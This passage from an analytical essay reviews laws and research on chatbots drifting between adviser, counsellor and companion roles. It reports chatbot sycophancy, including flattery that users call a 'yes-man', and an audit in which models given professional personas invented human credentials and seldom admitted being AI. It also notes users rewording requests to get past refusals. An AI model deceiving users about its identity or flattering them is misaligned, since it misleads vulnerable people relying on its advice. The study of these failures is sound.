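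Companies find disclosure easier to accept than restriction. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that they wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom said that AB 1064 might amount to a total ban for minors (Newsday, 2025). *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the outcome as largely a win for the technology groups that had lobbied on both bills. California has since gone further with SB 1119, signed in September 2026, which requires independent child-safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

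### Laws on licences and titles

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies directly to the Instagram therapists. It prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using terms that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice, including titles that state law reserves for such professionals. A chatbot message such as "My license number is LP94372" clearly violates the law, and "Dr Lane, your wellness coach" might too.

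The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025) is broader. It bars a company from stating, or knowingly programming its system to state, anything that "explicitly or implicitly indicates" that the system can provide professional mental health care, and from presenting the system as a therapist or counsellor. Several of the twelve companion laws contain similar rules, and Colorado's also covers dietitians and lawyers.

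These rules are the easiest to justify. A false licence has no value to the user, and an investigator can prove a violation with one screenshot. They may still be hard to enforce on platforms where anyone can create a character in a few minutes. In April 2026, three months after AB 489 took effect, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) recorded continuing concern about chatbots that claim to be doctors and psychologists.

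A more basic limit is that the rules work by protecting titles, and no state requires a license to use "friend," "coach" or "companion." A company can obey every title law and still let its chatbot counsel people for months, as long as the chatbot never says that it is counseling them.

### Laws against AI therapy

Some states therefore regulate the service as well as the title. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* of August 2025 bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administration and record-keeping but may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover many kinds of service.

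Nevada's prohibition is narrower. It covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, according to the text quoted in *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from NASW Nevada, the state's social workers' association. The prohibition probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant that improvises therapy, because nobody programmed it specifically to do that.

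*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with laws aimed specifically at mental health chatbots. Their list adds Delaware and Utah but omits Colorado, whose rules are in its companion chatbot law. Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them, so the total depends on what counts as a ban.

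California nearly joined them when SB 903 passed both houses almost unanimously, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have banned anyone from offering psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that the chatbot was a therapist. Within psychotherapy services, AI could have talked to patients therapeutically only with a licensed professional's review and approval or with FDA clearance for that use. No generative AI product had that clearance yet, so chatbots could not have used the second option at first.

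Under SB 903, a professional who wanted AI to record a session or screen patients would have had to explain the tool's specific purpose and get the patient's explicit agreement. Accepting general terms of use wouldn't have counted. This requirement is closer to the counsellors' rule on changing roles than anything in the companion laws is, but it covered only professionals' use of AI. The bill also made clear that an AI could respond to serious mental health concerns by suggesting a talk with a licensed professional, which is roughly what a careers adviser would do after hearing Petra's fourth message.

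The case for a ban is that clients trust a person who is trained and answerable for the work. Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists made this argument in a statement published by Senator Padilla's office, adding that AI can miss emotional cues, make psychotic episodes worse, or offer validation in place of therapy. Therapists have a financial interest in a ban, but the Character.AI tests support the point about validation.

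A ban can change what an app is called without changing how it talks to users. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on Earkick, an app whose makers at first avoided calling it a therapist. They adopted the word when users did, so that the app would show up in searches, and later dropped it. They also changed the app's description on their website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Slingshot AI instead stopped offering its wellness app, Ash, in Illinois.

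A therapy ban, like device law, also discourages candour, because the state can use a chatbot's statement that it is counselling someone as evidence against its maker.

Connecticut's restriction depends on what a product can do, so companies can't avoid it by changing the label. From 2027, with narrow exceptions, companies may not offer a companion chatbot to a minor there if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of offering mental health services. Almost any capable chatbot can produce something like counselling, so companies might exclude minors altogether.

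### No duty to announce a change of role

None of the statutes described here requires a chatbot to say when it changes roles during a conversation. Tobey and colleagues list no such duty among the main provisions of the twelve companion laws, although their summary may omit an unusual clause in one state's law. The table applies the main laws to Petra, an adult who knows she is using an AI.

| Law | What triggers the duty or prohibition | Likely effect on Petra's conversation |
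|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A person might not realise that the system is an AI | None |
| New York's companion law | The start of an interaction, then every three hours | One notice before her first message, if the product counts as a companion |
| California SB 243 | A reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human | Probably none |
| Utah HB 452 | First use, a gap of more than seven days, or a question about whether it is an AI | None, unless it counts as a mental health chatbot |
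| California AB 489 | Words that imply a licensed health professional | None, since it claims no title |
| Nevada AB 406 | A claim to provide mental health care, or a system specifically programmed to provide it | Probably none |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapy without a licensed professional | Uncertain; a cautious company might stop the questions about her sleep |

So Petra would at most learn something she already knew, or lose a conversation that may have been doing her some good. Every law in the table would allow the reply "Of course I am. I'm always here for you." A general ban on deceptive business practices, which Hengesbach and Winters want regulators to enforce against chatbots, might cover it, but a regulator would have to show that the promise misled people in a way that mattered to them.

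All twelve companion laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts during a conversation and respond at once, and Oregon's also requires further intervention if the user keeps expressing them after receiving crisis information. Legislators imposed these duties even though detection is imperfect, which partly answers the objection to a new duty that a chatbot can't reliably tell when its role has changed. The comparison supports only a modest duty, because suicidal thoughts are a narrower target than a shift from advice to counselling, and missing them is far worse. A message such as "I feel hopeless most days" might not trigger a crisis procedure but could still be enough to trigger a sentence about what the chatbot can't do.

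The seventh message is easier because Petra asks. Utah already requires a mental health chatbot to answer honestly when a user asks whether it is an AI. A legislature could extend that rule to every chatbot and to sincere questions about the relationship, such as "Are you my friend?" or "Are you my therapist?" The extended rule would work like the lawyer's duty to correct a misunderstanding. The company wouldn't have to classify the whole conversation, but the rule wouldn't help people who never think to ask.

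## Which roles people give to chatbots

The number of people who would never think to ask a chatbot "Are you my friend?" depends on what people use chatbots for and whether they notice when that use changes. Conversation records are a good source on how people use chatbots, but researchers have had to talk to users to learn whether they notice a change.

### What 300 people's records show

People may write their chats differently if they know that researchers will read them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by collecting past conversations. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users, half in the United States and half in four European countries. The users requested copies of their histories under European data protection law and donated them for a few dollars. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The analysis covers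 about 135,000 conversations between January 2023 and October 2025.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify which of three roles the user was giving ChatGPT in each turn (a message and its reply). An adviser ranks above the user and offers expertise. An assistant ranks below the user and carries out instructions. A companion is the user's equal and engages socially or with empathy.

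| | Adviser | Assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all turns | 47.6% | 38.1% | 14.2% |
| Most common topics within the role | Health (20.8%), finance (15.7%) | Email drafting (11.3%), languages (11%), making art (9%) | Roleplay (43.3%), mental health (24.3%) |
| Turns in which users revealed personal data | 18–20% | 18–20% | Over 35% |
| Conversations in which users took up a question or suggestion from ChatGPT | 25.3% | 34.4% | 42.3% |

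The product was sold as an assistant, but nearly half the time people treated it as an adviser, most often about their health or money. In a survey of the same 300 people, 67% said they used ChatGPT for daily life and decisions, and 45% for medical advice.

The companion figure is harder to interpret. The researchers checked 262 turns by hand and found that GPT-4o had chosen the right role in 72% of them. Errors at that rate could badly distort the companion category, which is the smallest. Roleplay also makes up more than two fifths of the category, and someone who wants ChatGPT to play a pirate isn't necessarily looking for a friend. The scheme has no counsellor role, so Petra's message about feeling hopeless would have to count as seeking either advice or company. Some of the mental health conversations under "companion" were probably closer to counselling.

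The rise in companion use is clearer than its exact level. In May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, about 40% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025, nearly 70% did. Over the same period, companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's use, while more than 80% of participants used ChatGPT as an adviser and as an assistant every month. Companion use has mostly spread among people who, like Petra, came to ChatGPT for something else and occasionally treat it as a companion. But companion turns make up 14.2% of all turns, well above the average participant's share, which suggests that a few heavy users account for much of the companion use.

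ChatGPT's language changed more than its users' did. Participants wrote to it as if to a person, for example with a greeting or a "please", in 20 to 30% of turns throughout. The share of ChatGPT's own messages with human-like language rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by the end of the period. The measure is loose, since saying "I" is enough to count, but the rise makes it hard to attribute the growth of companionship to users alone. Voice may matter too, since ChatGPT was a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns and 13.7% of the rest, though people who want company may prefer to talk.

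Records like these can't show what users believed. A user who types "thanks, you're a lifesaver" may think she has a friend or may just have good manners. The table counts a user as taking up a suggestion if she answered ChatGPT's follow-up question or accepted its offer to continue, which doesn't mean she relied on its advice. Karnam and colleagues labelled single turns to capture changes of role within a conversation, but their results give the share of each role, not how often the role changed within a conversation.

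### What the AI companies count

OpenAI's usage study, which Karnam and colleagues summarise, sorted conversations by purpose. Most fell under practical guidance, information seeking or writing. These categories are too broad to show whether the chatbot was acting as an adviser or an assistant.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used automated tools to search about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for "affective" ones, in which people had a personal exchange with Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. These included interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay, but not requests to write stories or dialogue. Affective conversations made up 2.9% of the total, and most were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up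 less than 0.5% of all conversations.

That is far from 14.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Karnam and colleagues counted turns by committed ChatGPT users and included any social or empathetic exchange, even in a conversation about something else. Anthropic counted whole conversations by both light and heavy users, and included only those motivated by an emotional need. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. A small share of conversations can still involve many people. In the ChatGPT records, companionship took up less than a tenth of the average participant's turns at a time when most participants tried it every month.

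Anthropic also reports that, as in Petra's case, longer coaching or counselling conversations "occasionally" turned into companionship, although the person hadn't come for that. It doesn't say how often. Because it studied separate conversations and didn't follow users over time, it would also miss someone who asked for coaching on Monday and came back for companionship on Thursday.

Its labels can also mislead. Some conversations labelled "counselling" came from mental health professionals who were using Claude as an assistant for clinical paperwork. People who checked the labels by hand also had trouble sorting conversations cleanly, which is some evidence that the roles themselves overlap.

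A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do, such as "Should I take the job?", and excluded requests for general information. In a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user, about 6% qualified. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The difference between the earlier study's 2.9% and this 6% doesn't show a trend, because the two studies counted different kinds of conversation. A question about debt, for example, can count as guidance without being affective.

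Petra's first message would have been in the second-largest group. Anthropic illustrates sycophancy, or excessive agreement, with a response telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and Petra's eighth message got that kind of answer. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

### What people say the roles are

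*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who already used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. All used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers interviewed everyone at the start of the six-month study, and smaller groups kept a diary for four weeks, joined focus groups and gave a second interview.

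Most of the 18 participants began by seeking help with emails, coursework or planning, not emotional support, and later moved on to arguments with a partner or worries about themselves. The paper calls this "relational drift", a term from earlier work. This kind of role drift is slower than Petra's and happens over weeks of conversations. People seldom noticed it happening. One participant couldn't remember how it started and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

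*What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes the first round of interviews from what is evidently the same project, so the two accounts don't corroborate each other. Interviewees called their chatbot a coach, a sounding board, a guide or a friend, including some who also insisted that it was "just a tool". The role they chose affected how they took what it said. Many described it less as someone to talk to than as a place to put their feelings. That is hard to fit into any scheme of roles, because people don't expect advice or loyalty from something they use like a diary.

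The 13 young adults in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* had more trouble working out which role the chatbot was playing. They were Asian, Black or Hispanic, aged 18 to 24, and spent two days in the summer of 2026 trying out ChatGPT and designing something better. They complained that a chatbot never says whether it is a therapist or something else, and that it offers every kind of support at first and announces its limits later. When one participant asked for help with grief, ChatGPT listed techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, as a clinician might, then a few turns later switched to crisis lines and referrals. Another participant objected that by then people may have confided their "most vulnerable information".

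The participants wanted a disclaimer "from the very beginning", but they did not want the chatbot to have fewer roles. One suggested a single system with several specialised therapists, including Asian American, Christian and queer ones, because non-Asian therapists can find it hard to understand a sense of duty to one's parents. This would raise the persona problem acutely, since the system has no ethnicity, faith or licence. The participants also disliked chatbots that acted as friends or family. One said it was off-putting when ChatGPT "pretends to be my best friend".

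They disagreed about how far the therapeutic role should go. One argued that imperfect support is better than none for people without insurance or in an abusive home. Others thought the chatbot should send people to human help as soon as possible.

The workshop also suggested that naming a role can mislead users who misunderstand it. Participants could say that a chatbot isn't a licensed therapist, but they weren't always clear about what a therapist does. They asked ChatGPT to talk like a counsellor, and one was frustrated that it wouldn't tell her whether she was right or wrong, although a counsellor wouldn't normally do that either. If ChatGPT had told her "I'm speaking as a counsellor", it would have confirmed her wrong expectation. She could have understood "I'll help you think this through, but I won't judge who was right" without knowing what counsellors do.

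Some participants also treated refusals as obstacles, and described rewording a request or starting a new chat until they got an answer. The researchers therefore recommend telling users whether a limit exists because the chatbot can't do something or because it shouldn't. They also want chatbots to explain their role before users disclose anything risky, since participants saw late warnings as a way of avoiding responsibility.

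Interviews and workshops can explain how a person came to see a chatbot as a friend, but 18 volunteers and 13 workshop participants can't show how common that is. People who volunteer to discuss their chatbot use for six months have probably thought about it more than most. Keeping a diary may also have made the participants notice habits that others would miss.

### What students expect of a coach and a friend

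People may object to a chatbot that claims to be their friend but still want a friendly one. *When AI Gives Advice* reports a survey in which 148 undergraduates at a North American university imagined they were about to message a chatbot about a personal problem. The researchers described the chatbot once as a coach or counsellor and once as a friend or companion, in random order. Each time, students picked the three to five qualities that mattered most.

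For the coach, participants tended to choose goal-focused guidance, professionalism, reliability, adaptation to their needs, trustworthiness and safety. For the friend, they focused more on manner, choosing warmth, humour, playfulness and a human touch. They also expected the friend to help them understand their emotions, which is a large part of what people go to counsellors for. They valued active listening and validation in both roles.

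The students then ranked the coach and the friend against an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a source of advice on their well-being. At every level of trust in AI, only a minority ranked the coach first. Students with more trust tended to prefer the friend, and those with little trust preferred the ordinary chatbot. Students with higher well-being were also more likely to prefer the friend, so in this group it wasn't mainly the unhappiest who wanted a companion.

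If that pattern holds more widely, it raises a safety concern, because the students most willing to believe an AI preferred the role for which they gave less weight to professionalism and reliability. But splitting 148 students into three levels of trust leaves only about 50 in each group, and all of them attended one university and were responding to an imagined conversation. The survey doesn't show whether trust leads people to choose a chatbot that acts as a friend, or whether they would act on what it told them. Answering those questions requires experiments that vary the chatbot's apparent role.

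The students and the young adults in the workshop may disagree less than they seem to. The students were choosing warmth and the young adults objected to pretence, but a chatbot can be warm without pretending.

### Why people come to depend on them

These studies record dependence, meaning how hard people find it to do without a chatbot, much better than reliance. Anthropic concedes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Its closest evidence is separate research on "disempowerment patterns", conversations that may weaken people's control over their own lives. It found that users tended to rate these conversations well at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. Most of these users had repeatedly sought guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions.

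Cost was a major reason for turning to a chatbot. Several of the people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had stopped therapy or couldn't start it. One couldn't pay $200, went to an online therapy company for a lower rate, and couldn't afford that either. Others had lost a therapist and their friends at once by moving for work or study. In the much larger Claude sample, users also told Claude that they had come because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. But 22% of people in those guidance conversations mentioned having sought support elsewhere, so a chatbot is often one source among several.

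Shame kept people from seeking even free help. Participants didn't want to wear out their friends or be the one who always has problems. One felt judged by any human listener, even those who weren't judging, but not by a chatbot. Another, who worked remotely and saw few people, used Claude as a "pseudo friend". A third said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

People who used a chatbot this way found it hard to stop because it was always available, whereas a therapy session ends at a set time. Diary entries recorded sessions of 15 minutes to four hours, some with the chat open in the background during cooking or work. Participants complained that the chatbot ended every reply with another question. When one told it to stop asking questions, it replied that it wouldn't bother them any more.

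Participants also kept chatting because the chatbot agreed with them. They called it a "yes-man", and some wrote standing instructions telling it not to flatter them. The instructions worked for a while but then had to be repeated, which is hardest to do when upset. One woman found that the chatbot's continued questions made her "spiral worse". After hours of chatting had upset her, a conversation with her human therapist calmed her down.

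Posts on Reddit suggest that people's worries about chatbots also vary with what they want from them. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used language models to analyse 5,126 posts from 47 mental health forums, written between November 2022 and August 2025 by people who had used AI for emotional support or were considering it. Emotional support was the most common purpose (18.0%), followed by practical help such as getting organised (12.6%) and learning about a condition (11.7%). Companionship accounted for 9.4%. About half the posts mentioned a risk, most often addiction or dependence, which was most closely associated with companionship.

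Aghakhani and Rezapour also used the idea of a therapeutic alliance, which psychologists divide into agreement on tasks, agreement on goals, and an emotional bond. They measured how closely each was associated with a positive rather than negative view of the AI, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Tasks scored 0.93 and goals 0.79, but bond only 0.12. People who felt close to a chatbot were therefore not much more likely to view it positively, and some who reported a strong bond and a bad experience described being addicted.

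The high scores are less informative than they look. Someone who writes "it helped me get through a panic attack" has both described a successful task and expressed a positive view, so the two measures are bound to agree. The low score for bond is more informative because nothing in the method forces it to be low. But the posts can't show whether companionship makes people dependent or whether people at risk of dependence look for companionship. They also come from people who chose to write about AI in a mental health forum, who may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

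Aghakhani and Rezapour conclude from the same posts that users mostly treat AI as a complement to human therapy, but the posts only partly support this. Of the 1,280 posts that compared the two, 639 described AI as worse, 478 as complementary and 163 as better. Many people seem to use AI even though they consider it worse than human therapy.

### How much role confusion contributes

The participants studied by Vecchione and colleagues knew they were talking to a machine and knew about its flattery and weak privacy, but they kept using it because they had nothing better. The researchers conclude that people lack better options rather than the information disclosure laws assume they lack, which would undercut much of the case for disclosure.

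The strongest evidence comes from a participant who had a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He described it as "a literal robot that doesn't care", so disclosing that it was an AI would have told him nothing new. His heart rate still went up when he talked to it. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind it, he said the persona had been "lobotomized", and he couldn't recreate it on another platform. He compared cutting back to withdrawal from an addiction.

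Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, but they often noticed only in hindsight that its role had changed, for example from planning their week to being their main confidant. Information sometimes changed what they did. One participant learned that some companion chatbots manipulate users who try to say goodbye, and began to avoid those platforms. That information was specific to how the product behaves, so it was closer to a role disclosure than to "I'm an AI".

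The researchers report that even people who recognised the drift rarely stopped, and mostly went on with mixed feelings. The researchers also say they began with the view that existing AI governance was inadequate, and they recruited only people who already used chatbots for support. The study had no comparison group of people who were just as short of money and company but had been told early on what the chatbot could and couldn't be for them, so it can't separate the effect of confusion from the effect of having no alternative.

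On this evidence, cost, shame, availability and agreement explain more of the dependence than confusion about roles does. Confusion seems to matter most when someone who came for help with a budget starts to confide in the chatbot but might still choose to call her sister instead. For someone with nobody to call, a disclosure of the chatbot's role would be accurate but would probably change very little.

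## Which roles models play and what they say about them

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, and researchers have begun to record which roles models play and what the models say about themselves.

### What OpenAI's rules ask of a model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a model receives by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (here, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override.

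OpenAI gives developers, who usually write the persona, "broad latitude" and notes that users may not be aware of the developer's messages.

The *Model Spec* uses the word "role" differently, to mean a label on each message that identifies its source, such as "developer", "user" or "assistant". The model is always the assistant, so in this sense Petra's chatbot has the same role from her first message to her last and has no change to announce.

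Models can set aside a guideline in response to a hint. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear without anyone mentioning the guideline against it. This is convenient for users, but a model's behaviour can also shift with the tone of a conversation when nobody has asked for a new role.

Two of the rules would have helped Petra. When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should assume that the earlier context still matters, so its answer to her eighth message should have taken her four months of savings into account. The model should also say when it can't carry out an instruction. If Petra had asked it to check on her the next day, it should have told her that it couldn't. This is close to a role disclosure, but it happens only if she makes a request that exposes the limit.

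OpenAI promises to be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, mainly by publishing the *Model Spec*. It encourages other companies that use its models to do the same but doesn't require them to. Neither this promise nor the ranking of instructions requires a model to tell a user which role it is playing.

Even a good opening statement about the model's role may not last through a long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which parts remain. The software could drop the statement at about the time Petra forgets it.

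In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) describe OpenAI's usage policies as allowing tailored medical or health advice only after a qualified professional has reviewed it, but they say the extent of oversight is unclear. A policy like this limits the chatbot's prescribed role without requiring the chatbot to explain it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which wouldn't cover Petra. Published rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, so finding out what the models do requires tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec partly a description of its models and partly a target for them.

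### Coding a supporter's replies

Ting and colleagues designed AROMA to identify the roles played in a conversation without using information about which roles had been assigned. They collected 7,515 conversations from 13 existing datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The conversations covered counselling, peer support and motivational interviewing, in which a practitioner uses questions and reflection to help people find their own reasons to change. Some were between two people, some between a person and an AI, and some between two AIs, with one playing the supporter and the other the person seeking help.

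The researchers divided the conversations into 99,872 segments, each containing a message from the seeker, the supporter's reply and the seeker's next message. They coded every reply for orientation and support type. Orientation is how the supporter responds to what the seeker has just said, whether by asking, repeating it back, acknowledging it or advising. Support type is nurturant if the reply attends to feelings, worth or belonging, and action-facilitating if it provides knowledge, options or resources.

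Simple tests help with borderline cases. To separate acknowledging from repeating back, a coder replaces the seeker's details with unrelated ones. "That sounds exhausting" would still fit if Petra had written about a newborn baby, so it is an acknowledgement. To identify advising, the coder removes the advice and checks whether anything meaningful remains.

Combining the two dimensions produces eight "role states". The table illustrates each with something a supporter might say to Petra.

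| | Nurturant | Action-facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Exploring: "What have the last few weeks been like for you?" | Suggesting: "Does your employer have a counselling service you could use?" |
| Repeating back | Reflecting: "So it's most days, and the job is only part of it." | Formulating: "What you describe sounds like symptoms of depression." |
| Acknowledging | Affirming: "It took courage to say that." | Relating: "I felt like that in my last job, and a fixed bedtime helped me." |
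| Advising | Reframing: "Staying for now could be a way of looking after yourself." | Directing: "Don't resign until you have a written offer." |

Formulating and Relating were so rare, at under 1% of segments, that the researchers analysed only the other six.

Two of the researchers coded 100 test segments separately and agreed on the orientation of 79. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then coded the whole collection. It matched the humans on 81% of the segments they had agreed on, but those were presumably the easier ones. On all 100 segments, it matched one coder 77% of the time and the other 69%.

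Human supporters' behaviour varied by setting. Counsellors explored in 49.1% of their turns and reflected in 21.5%. Peer supporters affirmed in 41.8% of theirs and directed much more often than counsellors. A role is therefore a mixture of states over a whole conversation, and one reply is seldom enough to identify it. For example, "Of course I am. I'm always here for you" and a counsellor's "It took courage to say that" would probably both count as Affirming.

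### How AI supporters differ from human ones

The AI supporters relied on Exploring far more than the human ones did. The largest difference was in Reflecting. Human counsellors reflected about 44 times for every 100 times they explored, while an AI in a comparable position would reflect about 4 times. This estimate uses an odds ratio of 0.09, which compares the AI's number of reflecting turns per exploring turn with a human's, after adjusting for the setting, the length of the turn, its position in the conversation and whether the seeker was human.

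The other odds ratios were 0.33 for Affirming, 0.55 for Directing and 0.64 for Reframing. Only Suggesting showed no clear difference. AI supporters also changed state less often. The supporter's state changed on 62% of consecutive pairs of turns in conversations between two humans, 52% in those between two AIs and 36% in those labelled human-AI.

The 36% is the least certain of these figures because it may partly describe human counsellors. One of the datasets labelled human-AI, PsyDial-LLM, combines replies from human counsellors with client messages that a language model rewrote to protect privacy. It supplies more than four fifths of the segments with that label, or about a third after the researchers limit each dataset to 2,000 segments. Ting and colleagues don't say whether the 36% includes this dataset.

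The 0.09 figure is more reliable because the calculation treats the supporter and the seeker separately. But about 6,000 of the roughly 9,900 AI replies it includes come from dialogues in which AI played both roles. Most of the rest come from two datasets. In one of them, the supporter was GPT-4, a 2023 model, with instructions that discouraged giving advice. Current models may behave differently.

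Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They gave the same scripted messages about a relationship problem and about depression to 17 therapists and the May 2024 versions of seven consumer chatbots. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions and asked people to elaborate 3.4 times, while the therapists made 3.0 suggestions and asked 6.6 times. The chatbots also offered more reassurance.

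Length may be part of the explanation. The chatbots wrote about 1,400 words each and the therapists about 400, and a long reply has room for sympathy, a question and several suggestions. Scholich and colleagues coded all of these, whereas Ting and colleagues coded only the main function of each reply. The chatbots in the Scholich study were also ordinary products without special instructions to act as counsellors. Together, the two studies suggest that the balance between asking questions and giving advice depends heavily on the AI's instructions. They don't support a general claim that AI mostly does one or the other.

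### Why a repetitive model can seem to have many roles

Even if AI supporters vary less than human ones, users can find an adviser, a counsellor and a friend in the same chatbot, because a role state describes a technique, while those three words describe a capacity. A chatbot can move from one capacity to another without changing state. For example, "How long have you been unhappy at work?" and "How long have you felt hopeless?" are both Exploring, but the first fits a conversation with a careers adviser and the second begins the work of a counsellor.

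Petra could tell from a human adviser's hesitation or softer voice that something had changed. If a model responds to a budget and to despair in much the same way, she loses that cue. Low variety could make role drift harder to notice, though Ting and colleagues didn't ask users what they noticed.

One dataset of real conversations with commercial chatbots, which people had chosen to share, hints at an even narrower range of roles. The chatbots' questions were nearly always nurturant, and their advice was nearly always practical. Human supporters mixed the two dimensions more freely, for instance by advising someone to see a loss differently.

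A system that announced role changes by detecting role states would often interrupt a good human counsellor, who changes technique all the time, and could miss the change at Petra's fourth message. It would work better if it looked for a change in what the user is asking for, or in what she could wrongly expect to happen next.

### Steering a model's role during a conversation

Companies usually set a role once, in the instructions that precede a conversation. Assigned roles change how models behave, including the risks in their answers to caregivers. Ting and colleagues wanted to see whether guiding an AI on every turn would make it more like human supporters.

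They first calculated from human conversations how often each state followed another, with separate estimates for the beginning, middle and end of conversations. In one set of counselling sessions, for example, a counsellor who had just explored explored again 55% of the time and reflected 30% of the time. Before each AI reply, their program used these probabilities to draw the next state at random, based on the state of the AI's previous reply, and instructed the model to produce it. The program then classified the new reply and repeated the process. Because each draw depends only on the current state and the phase of the conversation, the method is a form of Markov chain.

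The researchers tested this in 270 simulated conversations, with DeepSeek-V3 as the supporter and an AI as the seeker. They measured the difference between the mixture of states and the human mixture with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Steering reduced the divergence by 70% for counselling, 84% for peer support and 85% for motivational interviewing. More detailed instructions at the start had mixed results.

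The effect faded as the conversations went on. When the program called for Directing, the model complied 88.5% of the time in the first seven turns and 25.0% in the last six. Compliance also fell for Reflecting, from 82.3% to 32.9%, but rose for Affirming, from 51.7% to 73.2%. Late in a conversation, this model tended to offer validation even when told to do something else. Petra got a similar response to her eighth message, when she needed the figures again.

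The experiment used one model talking to simulated seekers, and no person judged whether the steered conversations were more helpful. A closer match to human supporters may not be desirable if an AI's strengths are different. The fading suggests that a company can't assume a model will stay in a role just because its instructions describe it. Steering also gives the user no information, so it could make an AI a more convincing counsellor while leaving her just as unsure about what it can do for her.

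### Personas and the admission of being an AI

Role states also omit a model's statements about itself. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* reports an audit of 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received six sets of instructions in turn. Four assigned a human profession (neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician), one described an ordinary AI assistant, and one was blank. Under each set, the model answered four questions about how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify relying on its own thinking. Fifty conversations for each combination produced 19,200 responses.

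The models were never asked directly whether they were AIs, but with neutral instructions they nearly always acknowledged it. Under the professional personas they did so 36.2% of the time on average, ranging from 24.0% for the neurosurgeon to 60.1% for the financial adviser. On the first question, about the source of its knowledge, the "neurosurgeon" acknowledged being an AI only 3.8% of the time. In one conversation it described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations.

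The test was demanding because the instructions assigned a false biography, which for the neurosurgeon included 25 years of experience. The models were partly following instructions, but they also invented details, as the Instagram therapists did with licence numbers.

A second experiment, with 12,800 responses, varied the neurosurgeon's instructions to see what would restore the admission.

| Change to the neurosurgeon's instructions | Responses acknowledging AI identity |
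|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| A general instruction to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The last sentence nearly tripled the rate without removing the persona, so most of the models could make the admission but needed a specific instruction. A general instruction to be honest barely helped, and telling the models that they were playing a part made them less likely to say so. With the specific instruction, the rate rose by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models but fell by eight points in one. Larger models did not reliably make the admission more often. A company would therefore have to test its own model with its own persona rather than rely on good results from another combination.

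The audit used one wording for each persona and didn't include the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Another language model judged the responses. Its labels matched a human's on 94.9% of 177 responses, but that human was the study's author.

An honest answer here is an identity disclosure, from which anyone weighing the medical advice learns that the neurosurgeon's knowledge comes from text instead of an operating theatre. The experiment didn't test role disclosure, which would need an instruction such as "If the user seems to misunderstand what you can do for them, correct them." Its results suggest that a company that wants role disclosure will have to ask for it in similarly specific terms, since a general commitment to honesty is unlikely to produce it.

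### Who gets a disclaimer

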